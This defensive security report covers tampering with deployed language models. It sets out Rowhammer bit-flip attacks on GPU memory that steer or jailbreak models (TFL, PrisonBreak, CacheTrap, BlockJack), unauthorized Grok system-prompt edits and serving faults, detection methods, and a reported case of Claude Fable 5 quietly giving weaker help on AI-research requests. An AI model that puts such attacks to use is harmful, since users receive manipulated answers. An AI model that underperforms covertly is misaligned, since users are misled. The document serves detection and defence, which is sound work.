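If the check ran every minute, reading the weights would take less than 0.1 percent of the GPU's time. Splitting the model evenly across two GPUs would halve that time. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, the check reads about as much data as generating one more token does.

This estimate is a minimum because it excludes the time needed to compute the hash. Sending the weights to the main processor would take much longer, 2.8 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second, and the processor might then take minutes to compute the hash. Repeated checks are therefore practical only if the GPU does the hashing, as Spoczynski and Melara proposed.

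The interval between checks matters because an attacker can undo an edit before the next check. If the edit needs to stay in place for only one minute and the server checks once an hour at a random time, the check has about a 1 in 60 chance of catching it. Checking every minute would leave the attacker very little time. An attacker who doesn't know when the target will ask the question has to leave the edit in place longer, which improves the defender's chances.

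Stealthium's library changed the weights while the program was preparing the model, so a server that computed its reference hash after that point would record the tampered weights as correct, and every later check would pass. An operator can avoid this by computing the reference hash on a separate, clean machine with the same software and settings. The publisher's checksum often won't work, because many servers convert or rearrange the weights as they load them. The operator also has to update the reference hash after legitimate changes, such as merging an adapter into the weights.

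Marking the weights' memory as read-only, where the GPU's software supports it, can prevent some edits. Inference only reads the weights, so the restriction doesn't interfere with normal work, and an attempt to write causes an error that staff can investigate. But the program that sets the restriction can usually lift it, and so can a malicious library running as part of that program. A DPU may also bypass the restriction by writing to memory directly.

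Tracing GPU launches can show investigators which code changed the weights, and so which package to remove. A hash shows only that the weights changed, but it can also detect edits that involve no launch, so the two work well together.

### Why the host can deceive its own checker

An intruder who controls the host can falsify these checks as well as the host's logs. For instance, an altered GPU driver could give the checker a clean copy of the weights while the model uses the tampered ones.

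Bohling, Mueller and colleagues (2020) demonstrated a similar deception on ordinary servers. Linux includes a system called IMA that records a hash of each program file before the file runs. They made a server run a malicious file while IMA recorded the expected hash. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns about monitoring tools that use small programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Those programs may be compromised, which would make the tools display false data.

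A defender on another machine can make deception harder by sending a new random number with each request. The host must return a hash of the number and the weights together, so an intruder can't reuse an earlier answer. But an intruder who has kept the original values of the altered weights could still pass each check by putting them back just beforehand. For the single Llama matrix described above, those values would take up only about 117 megabytes.

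Attestation requires less trust in the host, because the hardware signs the record. But Intel notes that attestation mainly covers boot and launch, and NVIDIA says it typically happens once, at startup. A later edit to the weights would not appear in that record.

The DPU is a useful place to run a checker because it can read the server's memory without help from the server's operating system. But it is also one of the two components from which Eclypsium's attack can start, so an operator must make sure that nobody has tampered with its firmware before using it this way.

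### Verifying firmware

Firmware verification resembles the checks on model files. A device checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware before running it, and the operator can separately compare the stored firmware with known-good copies. This takes a lot of work, because Eclypsium counts dozens of components and thousands of program files in each AI server.

Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* lists the constant movement of servers between customers who rent whole machines as a source of risk. A customer with full control of a server might alter its firmware and leave the change in place for the next customer. The provider should therefore verify the firmware every time a server passes to a new customer.

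Firmware also complicates recovery from a break-in. Rebuilding the host from a clean image replaces the contents of the disk but not the firmware on the BMC and DPU. An intruder who had altered that firmware could edit the weights again after every restart, and the model would keep giving the same wrong answers on a machine that staff believed was clean. Staff need to verify or reinstall the firmware before they reload the model.

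A firmware check, like a checksum of a model file, covers only the stored copy. An attacker who exploits a flaw in genuine firmware can take over the copy running in the device's memory without changing the stored one, so the check still passes. Operators therefore need to install firmware updates promptly and keep the management connections of BMCs and DPUs on a restricted network. They should also record every login to these devices on a separate machine, because an unexplained login to the BMC may be the only evidence left if the server restarts and the edited weights disappear.

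## Bit flips in GPU memory: from GPUHammer to GPUThor

Eclypsium's attack started from a component that already had permission to write to the server's memory. A program using Rowhammer doesn't need that permission, because it changes somebody else's data by repeatedly reading its own.

Servers and GPUs keep their working data in DRAM, memory chips that store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells sit in rows, and to read a single bit, the chip must activate the whole row. Each activation makes a little charge leak from the cells in neighbouring rows. Normally this does no harm, because the chip refreshes every row in GPU memory at least once every 32 milliseconds. But if a program activates one row thousands of times between refreshes, a weak cell next to it can lose enough charge to flip its bit.

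Bit flips have become easier to cause as manufacturers have packed memory cells more tightly. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which causing a flip took 139,000 activations in DDR3, an older generation of ordinary computer memory, and about 10,000 in its successor, DDR4.

Computers keep programs apart by controlling which addresses each one can read and write. This doesn't stop a Rowhammer program, because it uses only its own addresses. Modern memory chips are also designed to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly bypassed that defence.

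### What one flip does to a weight

Many language models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction. For ordinary positive numbers, the value is:

2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction/128)

Take the weight 0.015625, which is 2^−6. Its exponent is 121 and its fraction is 0. The top exponent bit counts for 128, so flipping it from 0 to 1 raises the exponent to 249:

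| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 01111001 (121) | 0000000 | 2^−6 = 0.015625 |
| After | 0 | 11111001 (249) | 0000000 | 2^122 ≈ 5.3 × 10^36 |

A weight this large dominates its layer's sums. Almost every weight in a language model is smaller than 2, so its top exponent bit is 0 and flipping that bit can cause the same kind of damage. Flipping the last fraction bit would change 0.015625 only to about 0.015747, which probably nobody would notice.

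Other formats limit the damage. In FP16, another 16-bit format, the same weight would become 1,024. Int8 stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, so no flip can take the stored number outside that range.

### From damaged models to control of the host

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, of the University of Toronto, were the first to flip bits this way on a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a 48-gigabyte GDDR6 workstation card that cloud providers also rent out. They hammered four of its memory banks and got eight flips. They used single flips to damage five image-recognition models, cutting their accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. The Hacker News (2025) reported that one model's accuracy fell from about 80 percent to under 1 percent.

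The attack was useful for sabotage, but it gave the attacker little control over the wrong answers.

In April 2026 three research teams published more powerful attacks, which use bit flips to corrupt a GPU's page tables. These tables translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory, and they are stored in the same chips as everyone's data. If a flip changes an entry in the attacker's own page table, one of the attacker's addresses can end up pointing to another page table. The attacker can then rewrite that table and reach everything in the GPU's memory.

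In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this access to copy a language model's weights and steal cryptographic keys. They also changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that does the multiplications for many AI models. This cut accuracy from as much as 80 percent to zero without changing any weights. Repeatedly hashing the loaded weights would have missed this, so the hash also needs to cover the program code in GPU memory.

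An attacker who can write anywhere in GPU memory could also use ROME to make a precise edit to a model. They would need only one suitable bit flip to gain that access, and could then write any values.

The other two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, spread from the GPU to the host. A GPU can read and write the host's main memory directly, and an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can point it at the operating system's data. The IOMMU, the hardware filter that also restricts hijacked network cards, stopped both attacks when it was on.

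GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU on, because the IOMMU limits where a device can write but doesn't check what it writes. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to the part of the host's memory where the GPU and its driver exchange messages. Lin and colleagues put false data there. The driver treated the data as valid and overwrote parts of the operating system's memory, which gave the attacker full control of the host.

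The table shows results for the RTX A6000. The flip counts come from each attack's own paper, as compiled in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the five.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Demonstrated result | Works with error correction on? | Reaches the host with the IOMMU on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Damaged models | No | Did not target the host |
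| GeForge (April 2026) | 18 | Control of the host | No | No |
| GPUBreach (April 2026) | 45 | Control of the host | No | Yes |
| GDDRHammer (April 2026) | 758 | Control of the host | No | No |
| GPUThor (August 2026) | 114,488 | Control of the host | Yes | Yes, in one of two versions |

### GPUThor and error-correcting memory

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data so that the card can detect and repair errors. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that one extra byte protects every 16 bytes of data. The card repairs a single flipped bit in that group, but if two flip, it can only detect the error. Three flips can look like a single error in a fourth bit, and the card then flips that bit too and delivers wrong data.

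ECC stopped the first four attacks because they produced so few flips that two rarely fell in the same group. GPUThor hammers much harder. Tests with ECC off on four memory banks in each of four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, gave projected rates of between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte. Those banks had 387 groups with two flips and two groups with three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triples.

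The researchers rented the A4000, A4500 and A5000 from a cloud provider that gave them no way to turn ECC on, so they could test ECC only on their own A6000. On that card, GPUThor caused one silent error and 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair. The detected errors occurred about once an hour. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000 to Gain Host* (2026) reported half that rate, based on a single memory bank.

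Each detected error stops every program on the card until somebody resets the card. If a reset takes 18 minutes, a card under constant attack would be unavailable for about five and a half hours a day. Within 18 hours, the test card had also flagged itself as defective and eligible for replacement.

The researchers also took control of the host with ECC on, in two ways. First, they used the silent error to follow the GPUBreach route, which works even with the IOMMU on. Second, they used detected errors. The card takes about 10 milliseconds to shut its programs down after one, which gave the attacking program enough time to use a corrupted page table and take over the host, but only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for this second method.

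Preparing the attack took about four days and carrying it out took less than two minutes. With ECC off, the whole process took 1.1 minutes on the same card.

The GPUThor paper demonstrates a takeover with ECC on only on the A6000, and only for an attacker who had the card to themselves. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes one on all four cards. The multiple flips on the other three cards suggest that ECC would not fully protect them either, but nobody has shown a takeover on them.

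### Which GPUs are vulnerable

All four cards belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation and use GDDR6 memory. GeForge also worked on the RTX 3060, an Ampere gaming card, where it produced 1,171 flips according to Schneier on Security. TechSpot reports that GDDRHammer also threatens systems with cards from the next generation, Ada Lovelace. But GPUThor caused no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards its developers tried.

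The largest AI models usually run on data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked chips. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips when they tested GPUHammer on an A100, and GPUThor caused none on HBM cards either. According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA also says that the tested HBM2e devices showed no flips under the same access patterns.

This is reassuring but doesn't prove that HBM is safe, because the researchers developed their patterns for GDDR6 and a different pattern might work on HBM. In laboratory tests of HBM2, an older type, bits flipped after about 20,000 activations, so the physical weakness exists. A program on a real GPU would still have to reach that number between refreshes and get past the chip's defences.

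The Next Web also asks whether the takeover would work on the A100. The paper makes the narrower point that the A100's error correction would also miss a triple flip. An attacker would first need a way to cause one.

Some data-centre cards use GDDR6, so operators should check each card's memory type rather than rely on the "data centre" label. OSG (2026), a US consortium that pools computers for research, warned its members that NVIDIA's A10, which has been in its network, uses this memory. NVIDIA has not confirmed that the A10 is vulnerable.

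### Who shares a GPU

To damage another customer's data with Rowhammer, an attacker has to run a program on the same GPU. Some cloud services, such as Google's Kubernetes service, have an option that lets customers take turns on one GPU, which is called time-sharing. NVIDIA also has software that lets several customers' programs run on a GPU at the same time. The Next Web calls time-sharing common in cloud AI services, but neither it nor the Rowhammer papers give a figure for how common it is.

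Sharing a GPU makes most sense for small models, because a large language model can fill one or more GPUs by itself, leaving no room for a stranger's program. The hospital's chatbot is therefore at greater risk if it runs a small model on part of a cheap rented GPU.

Patients who use the chatbot also share its GPU, but they can send only text. They can't run a program that controls which rows of memory the GPU activates, so they can't carry out any of these attacks.

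A GPU used by only one customer can still run untrusted code, such as a package from a public index or a program written by an AI agent. A malicious library inside the inference server can already edit the weights directly, as Stealthium's did. Rowhammer would also give it control of the whole host.

### Making a model give a chosen answer

To steer a model with flips instead of ruining it, an attacker has to work out which bits would produce the desired answer.

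In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) searched for small sets of bit flips that would make language models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families give chosen false answers to chosen questions, while leaving other answers mostly unchanged. Fewer than 50 flips were enough. In one example, the altered model named William Henry Harrison as the first US president but still answered unrelated questions correctly. According to *BlockJack*, a later study of related attacks, *TFL* also demonstrated the flips physically, using Rowhammer on a computer's main memory rather than a GPU's.

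The search requires a full copy of the weights, so models that anyone can download are the easiest targets. Guo and colleagues also note that manipulating int8 models generally takes more bit flips.

An earlier study, PrisonBreak, flipped no more than 25 bits to make language models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. It also demonstrated Rowhammer on GPU memory. The result resembles Prime Intellect's substitute model, but nobody would have to load a new file, so the change would not appear in a log of model loads.

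The main difficulty is that Rowhammer can flip only weak cells. Even on the A5000, the most vulnerable card, GPUThor flipped about one bit in 22,000. GPUHammer's rate on the A6000 was about one in 500 million. Fifty chosen bits would almost never all fall on weak cells by chance, so the attacker would have to influence where the server stores the weights or find a different set of bits that works. Taking over the page tables looks easier, because it lets the attacker write to any weight.

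Either way, repeatedly hashing the loaded weights would detect the change. Reloading the model would not repair the weak cells, so the attacker could try again.

### Changing the KV cache

The KV cache, which stores the intermediate results of a conversation, changes with every token, so an operator can't compare it with a fixed reference value. An attacker can also alter it without changing the weights.

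Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025), in *CacheTrap*, flipped one bit in a cached value to make the model produce an answer of their choice. The attack worked nearly 100 percent of the time across five open models, which behaved normally without the flip. Unlike TFL, it requires knowing only the model's architecture, which companies often publish, and not its weights. An attacker can therefore prepare the attack on a public model and use it against a company's private version.

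The researchers simulated the flip by changing the stored value in software. They separately reproduced GPUHammer's flips on hardware but did not combine the two in an attack on a live service. A real attacker would have to find the right cache entry and flip its bit while the server was using it. If the attack succeeded, most of the evidence would disappear when the server discarded the entry.

*BlockJack* (November 2026) redirects a request to another user's cache by changing one entry in the server's block table. In vLLM, a popular open-source inference server, this table lists the numbers of each request's cache blocks, which might each hold 16 tokens.

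Suppose a patient tells the hospital's chatbot about crushing chest pain, and the server stores the message in blocks 9 and 4. In binary, 4 is 0100. If the last bit flips, the entry becomes 0101, or 5. Block 5 holds part of an attacker's message about mild heartburn that went away after an antacid. The model now answers the patient using half of one message and half of the other. (The numbers and messages are invented.)

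The weights, the logged question and the cached values in both blocks are all correct. Only the table entry is wrong, and 5 is a valid block number. A random flip is much more likely to matter here than in the weights, because models can still work well after many small changes to their weights, while any change to a block number makes the server read from the wrong place.

The researchers tested seven models on 248 medical scenarios based on real patients' messages. Other language models judged that between 5.2 and 41.1 percent of the altered answers, depending on the tested model and the conditions, recommended less urgent care while still seeming to fit the patient's question. These figures cover only successful redirections and don't measure how often an attacker would achieve one. Changing the attacker's own table entry instead can reveal another user's conversation.

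The researchers demonstrated both versions on vLLM with physical Rowhammer. For two other inference servers, SGLang and Sonar, they simulated the fault in software.

A software patch can fix this weakness by making the server check that a block belongs to the request before reading it. The developers of vLLM and Sonar confirmed the problem and proposed patches of this kind, which the researchers tested successfully. The check adds some work to every answer, so operators who care most about speed may turn it off if they can.

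### Defences and NVIDIA's advice

Lin and colleagues reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA published new guidance on 21 August. According to OSG's summary, NVIDIA recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, choosing data-centre products where security matters most, monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each GPU. OSG adds that ECC alone is not a complete defence and that a driver update can't fully fix a hardware weakness.

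The researchers go further, calling ECC "easily bypassed" and advising cloud providers not to share a GPU between customers who don't trust each other. The two sides differ mostly in emphasis, since both want ECC on and error counts monitored. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. That is accurate for the 26 usable detected errors, but the one silent error got past the IOMMU as well.

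ECC is still worth having. On the A6000, it turned 94 of the 95 errors it could not repair into crashes, which an operator will notice much sooner than a wrong answer. It also lengthened the attacker's preparation from about a minute to four days.

ECC takes up about 6 percent of the memory, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes, and can slow a GDDR6 card by up to 10 percent. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out GDDR6 cards with ECC off by default. A hospital that rents a GPU should ask whether ECC is on, because it may not be able to change the setting.

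Alerts on corrected errors require almost no resources. A healthy card has few such errors, while a card under attack may have thousands. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops, so the alert threshold should be well below that. The card counts a silent triple flip as one more corrected error, so a sudden rise may be the only sign that it has delivered wrong data. The host should send these counts to another machine as they arrive, along with its other logs.

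Giving each customer a whole GPU stops one customer from hammering another's data. It costs more, especially for small models that would leave most of the card idle, and it doesn't protect against malicious code that the customer installs. A provider could limit the expense by offering dedicated GPUs only for uses such as medical advice.

A lasting solution requires new memory. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction and chips that count how often each row is activated and refresh neighbouring rows in time to prevent flips. They note that it is still unknown how much storage and delay this would add on GPUs. Some newer GPUs already correct errors inside the memory chip, but several flips at once could defeat this correction too, and because the chip repairs single errors itself, the operator sees fewer warnings.

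The researchers planned to release GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026, so operators of the four affected cards should assume attackers can get it. They should move other customers' programs and untrusted code off any card that serves a model people rely on.

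## Changed answers from an unchanged model: xAI's prompt edits and Anthropic's serving faults

In 2025, users of two large AI providers got different answers from models whose weights had not changed. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, someone with internal access edited the system prompt of the chatbot Grok. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, three faults in the serving software made answers worse. Neither case was an outside attack. Both companies published causes and dates, which show how long a provider can take to understand a change in its own service.

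### The edits to Grok's prompt

The system prompt goes to the model with every request, so one edit can affect every user. The person making the edit needs only permission to change the prompt's text and can write the change in plain English.

In February 2025 users found a new line in Grok's prompt: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." xAI let users read the prompt, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). The line also appeared when users displayed the model's reasoning (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out. eWeek reports that he also said code reviewers had missed the change. Babuschkin thought the episode showed the value of open prompts,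 which seems fair, though it also means that xAI relied on users to catch its reviewers' mistake.

The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. X users asked Grok about ordinary subjects, such as why business software is hard to replace, and got replies about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement the next day, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the review process. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the fault lasted a few hours and that xAI did not explain how the person got such access.

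Grok's posts blamed a "rogue employee". Defenders should give no weight to a model's account of how it was tampered with, because the model can't inspect the company's records and may only be repeating what people have written about the incident.

### Whether the promised controls worked

After the May edit, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and to prevent employees from changing them without review. It also promised a 24-hour monitoring team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

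These controls did not prevent a worse incident less than two months later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that Grok's bot depended on, and the update brought back a set of old instructions. Grok began posting antisemitic messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI noticed the next morning, and that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. xAI's engineers then tested the instructions and blamed three for the behaviour, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

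The software developer Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this instruction never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Someone reading the public prompts would have seen this warning sign but not the lines that xAI later blamed. Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live, because xAI's manual process was clearly inadequate.

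xAI kept publishing for a while. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that it was regularly releasing the full text. But in September 2026 xAI's GitHub page still gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to the prompts, although the company had updated other projects that month. Either Grok had run on the same instructions for ten months or, more likely, the public copy was out of date.

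In August 2026, outsiders got Grok to repeat offensive text by putting it in their X profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). They did not edit the system prompt, so checking it would not have revealed the manipulation.

### Protecting the prompt

An intruder could edit a system prompt as easily as an employee could. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the security company CodeWall describes breaking into the database behind Lilli, a chatbot used by McKinsey's staff. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, and CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them without releasing new code. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that 95 prompts were writable. According to D'Angelo's *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, McKinsey said it fixed the problem within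 hours and that investigators found no evidence of access to client data. D'Angelo adds that CodeWall did not publish the exact details of the break-in, which makes its account harder to verify.

Operators can protect prompts much as they protect model files, starting by giving the chatbot's account read-only access. They should also keep the prompt under version control, which records who changed each line and when, and have a second person approve every change before release.

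A rule about prompt edits might not have applied in July, when old instructions reached Grok through a code update. The server should therefore also compute a checksum of the finished system prompt just before sending it to the model, and compare it with the checksum of the approved version. The checksum can leave out parts of the prompt that legitimately vary, such as the date. This check would probably have caught the May and July changes, but it might not have caught the February one, because a line that gets past the reviewers becomes part of the approved version.

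### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults that affected several Claude models. Anthropic ran these models on three kinds of chip and also sold access through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

| Fault | Began | What it did to answers | Requests or models affected | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long prompts, which gave worse answers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix began on 4 September |
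| Server configuration | 25 August | Put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious errors in code | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Compilation | 25 or 26 August | Sometimes removed the most likely next token | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model |

The third fault involved the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's TPU chips. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks one partly at random. To save time, the server used a shortcut to find the most likely tokens, but it occasionally returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until Anthropic removed the workaround in August, when its engineers thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

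Suppose the hospital's chatbot is about to describe taking ibuprofen with warfarin, and the model gives "dangerous" a probability of 90 percent, "risky" 8 percent and "safe" 2 percent. If the server loses "dangerous", it has to choose between the other two, and the chance of "safe" rises from 2 to 20 percent. The weights and the model's calculations are correct, but the patient is ten times as likely to get the wrong answer. (The probabilities are invented.)

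Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints. It opened an investigation in late August. An early status notice, which Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, attributed 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1 to a software release that Anthropic had already reversed. The routing fault was still getting worse. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the fault peaked two days later. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but staff did not immediately connect the increase to the change.

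Anthropic began deploying a fix 30 days after the routing fault started, and the rollout took additional time. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. The share of requests affected also depended on where customers bought access. It never exceeded 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and was less than 0.0004 percent of requests on Vertex AI.

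Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and could still finish a test task. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The compiler fault was particularly hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

### Later reports from OpenAI and Anthropic

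OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small causes rather than one large one. Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI removed. A separate bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. OpenAI also improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer, a link between complaints and causes that Anthropic had lacked.

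*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another series of problems at Anthropic, in spring 2026. On 4 March Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default, and on 7 April it reversed the change after complaints. On 26 March a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made the model forgetful until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt instructing the model to keep its text short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the line, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

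Fortune (2026) reported that an executive at the chip maker AMD had by then called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. Tests sent straight to the model would not have revealed the 2026 problems, because the changes were in Claude Code and related products built around the model. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of tests on every change to the prompt. The equivalent for the hospital is to send test questions through the same app that patients use.

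### Canary prompts and comparisons between servers

A canary prompt is a fixed test question that an operator sends regularly to a live model to see whether its answers have changed. The hospital might ask about ibuprofen and warfarin every hour and check that the answer still warns of bleeding. It should score the answer's meaning, because the wording will vary even when nothing is wrong.

Almost any canary would have exposed Grok's May edit, because that edit affected unrelated conversations. Detecting the February edit would have required a question about who spreads misinformation. A useful set of canaries therefore includes ordinary questions, questions where a wrong answer would do serious harm, and a few requests that the model should refuse. Automatic checks on the form of answers also help, such as the test for unexpected characters that Anthropic added to its release process after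 the configuration fault.

The operator should also record which server answered each canary, because the overall pass rate can hide faults that affect only some servers. Suppose, for illustration, that healthy servers pass 90 percent of the tests and misconfigured ones pass 60 percent. The overall pass rate falls by only 0.24 percentage points when 0.8 percent of requests go to the misconfigured servers, and by 4.8 points when 16 percent do. Comparing the two groups of servers would show a 30-point gap from the first day.

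Customers usually can't make this comparison, because they don't choose the server and often can't tell which one answered. They can still test the service as a whole with statistical methods.

### False alarms

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 canary checks a day, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing when nothing is wrong:

1,000 × 0.01 = 10 false alarms a day

Staff who investigate ten false alarms every day will probably start ignoring alarms, and may then miss a real one. Repeating each failed check would remove most of the false alarms, but the repeat must go to the same server. A different server will probably be healthy, and staff will then dismiss a real problem as chance.

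Staff can also look for failures that cluster. If the operator checks each of its 100 servers ten times a day, and ten checks fail by chance each day, those failures will mostly fall on different servers. If staff investigate only when a server fails at least three of its ten checks, they will investigate a healthy server about once every three months. They will still catch a server that fails half its checks on about 95 percent of days. These figures assume that checks fail independently, but a badly worded question could fail on many servers at once.

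Detecting smaller changes takes many more tests. MarginLab, an independent project, runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem prompted the project, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. With 50 tasks, the score has to change by about 13.8 percent to be statistically significant, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. The threshold falls to 4.8 percent with 350 tasks and 2.3 percent with 1,400. The faulty prompt line of April 2026 was live for four days, or about 200 tasks, so the tracker would probably have missed a 3 percent drop. If staff acted on every daily result that crossed the threshold, they would also respond to about 18 false alarms a year.

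### A deliberate change for a few users

In June 2026, Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, gave less effective help with requests about developing advanced language models, without telling users. This was company policy, and Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card, a long document describing the model. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

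The limits affected about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to WhyOps' *Claude Fable 5 controversy*. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 74 percent chance of including no affected requests. The system card disclosed the policy, but an attacker would not disclose a change. To find a narrow change, a defender has to guess which subjects an attacker would choose and test those heavily. Those tests will still miss the change if it applies only to one customer's account and the tests come from another.

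Anthropic took a month to begin fixing a fault that affected at least 0.8 percent of requests to one model, although nobody was trying to hide it and users were complaining. A deliberate change that affected a handful of the hospital's patients could last much longer, because few of them would complain and the others would report that the chatbot worked normally.

Attacks are harder to catch than faults. The routing fault affected test questions and customers' questions alike, but an attacker can leave recognisable tests alone and undo the change when staff start investigating. A fault also tends to lower quality in general, whereas an attacker can keep the model's quality high, as happened with the substitute at Prime Intellect.

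However, some attacks may be easier to reproduce than Anthropic's compiler fault, which appeared and disappeared as unrelated conditions changed. An attacker usually wants the false answer to appear every time the target asks, so a patient who reports dangerous advice may be able to get it again from the same account, and engineers can then study it.

Anthropic's engineers fixed most of the faults by reversing or correcting their own recent changes. After an attack, there may be no such change to reverse. If answers change and the release records show no cause, staff should treat the problem as a possible break-in.

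## Testing from outside whether an API serves the promised model

Anthropic's engineers could compare servers and look up recent releases, but most customers can't. They use the model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and get back text and perhaps a model name. Anyone who controls the service can make it return any name, so customers have to judge from the text.

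A customer can learn little from a single answer, because a language model picks each token partly at random. Two identical copies of a model will word their advice about ibuprofen differently. The customer can learn more by collecting many answers from both the service and a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts and settings. If the hospital's chatbot uses an open model, the trusted copy could be a signed model file running on the hospital's own machine. The customer then uses a two-sample test to check whether both sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution.

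Such a test can raise a false alarm about an honest service or miss a dishonest one. Its power is the chance that it flags a service whose model differs from the promised one. The false alarm rate and the power both matter, because a test that never flags anything raises no false alarms but has zero power.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a practical audit. Their test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. It then takes three averages of that count: A between answers from the trusted copy, B between answers from the service, and C between one answer from each. The result is:

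A + B − 2C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the averages are A = 12, B = 14 and C = 9. The result is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero. To see how large the result could be by chance, the auditor mixes the two sets, splits them at random and repeats the calculation many times. The service fails if 8 is larger than 95 percent of those results, which gives an honest service a 5 percent chance of failing.

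Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They used 25 prompts and collected 250 answers from each side, about ten per prompt. When they compressed the weights or added a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-made), the test had a median power of 77.4 percent. It had more than 50 percent power against a model they had fine-tuned for only 42 steps.

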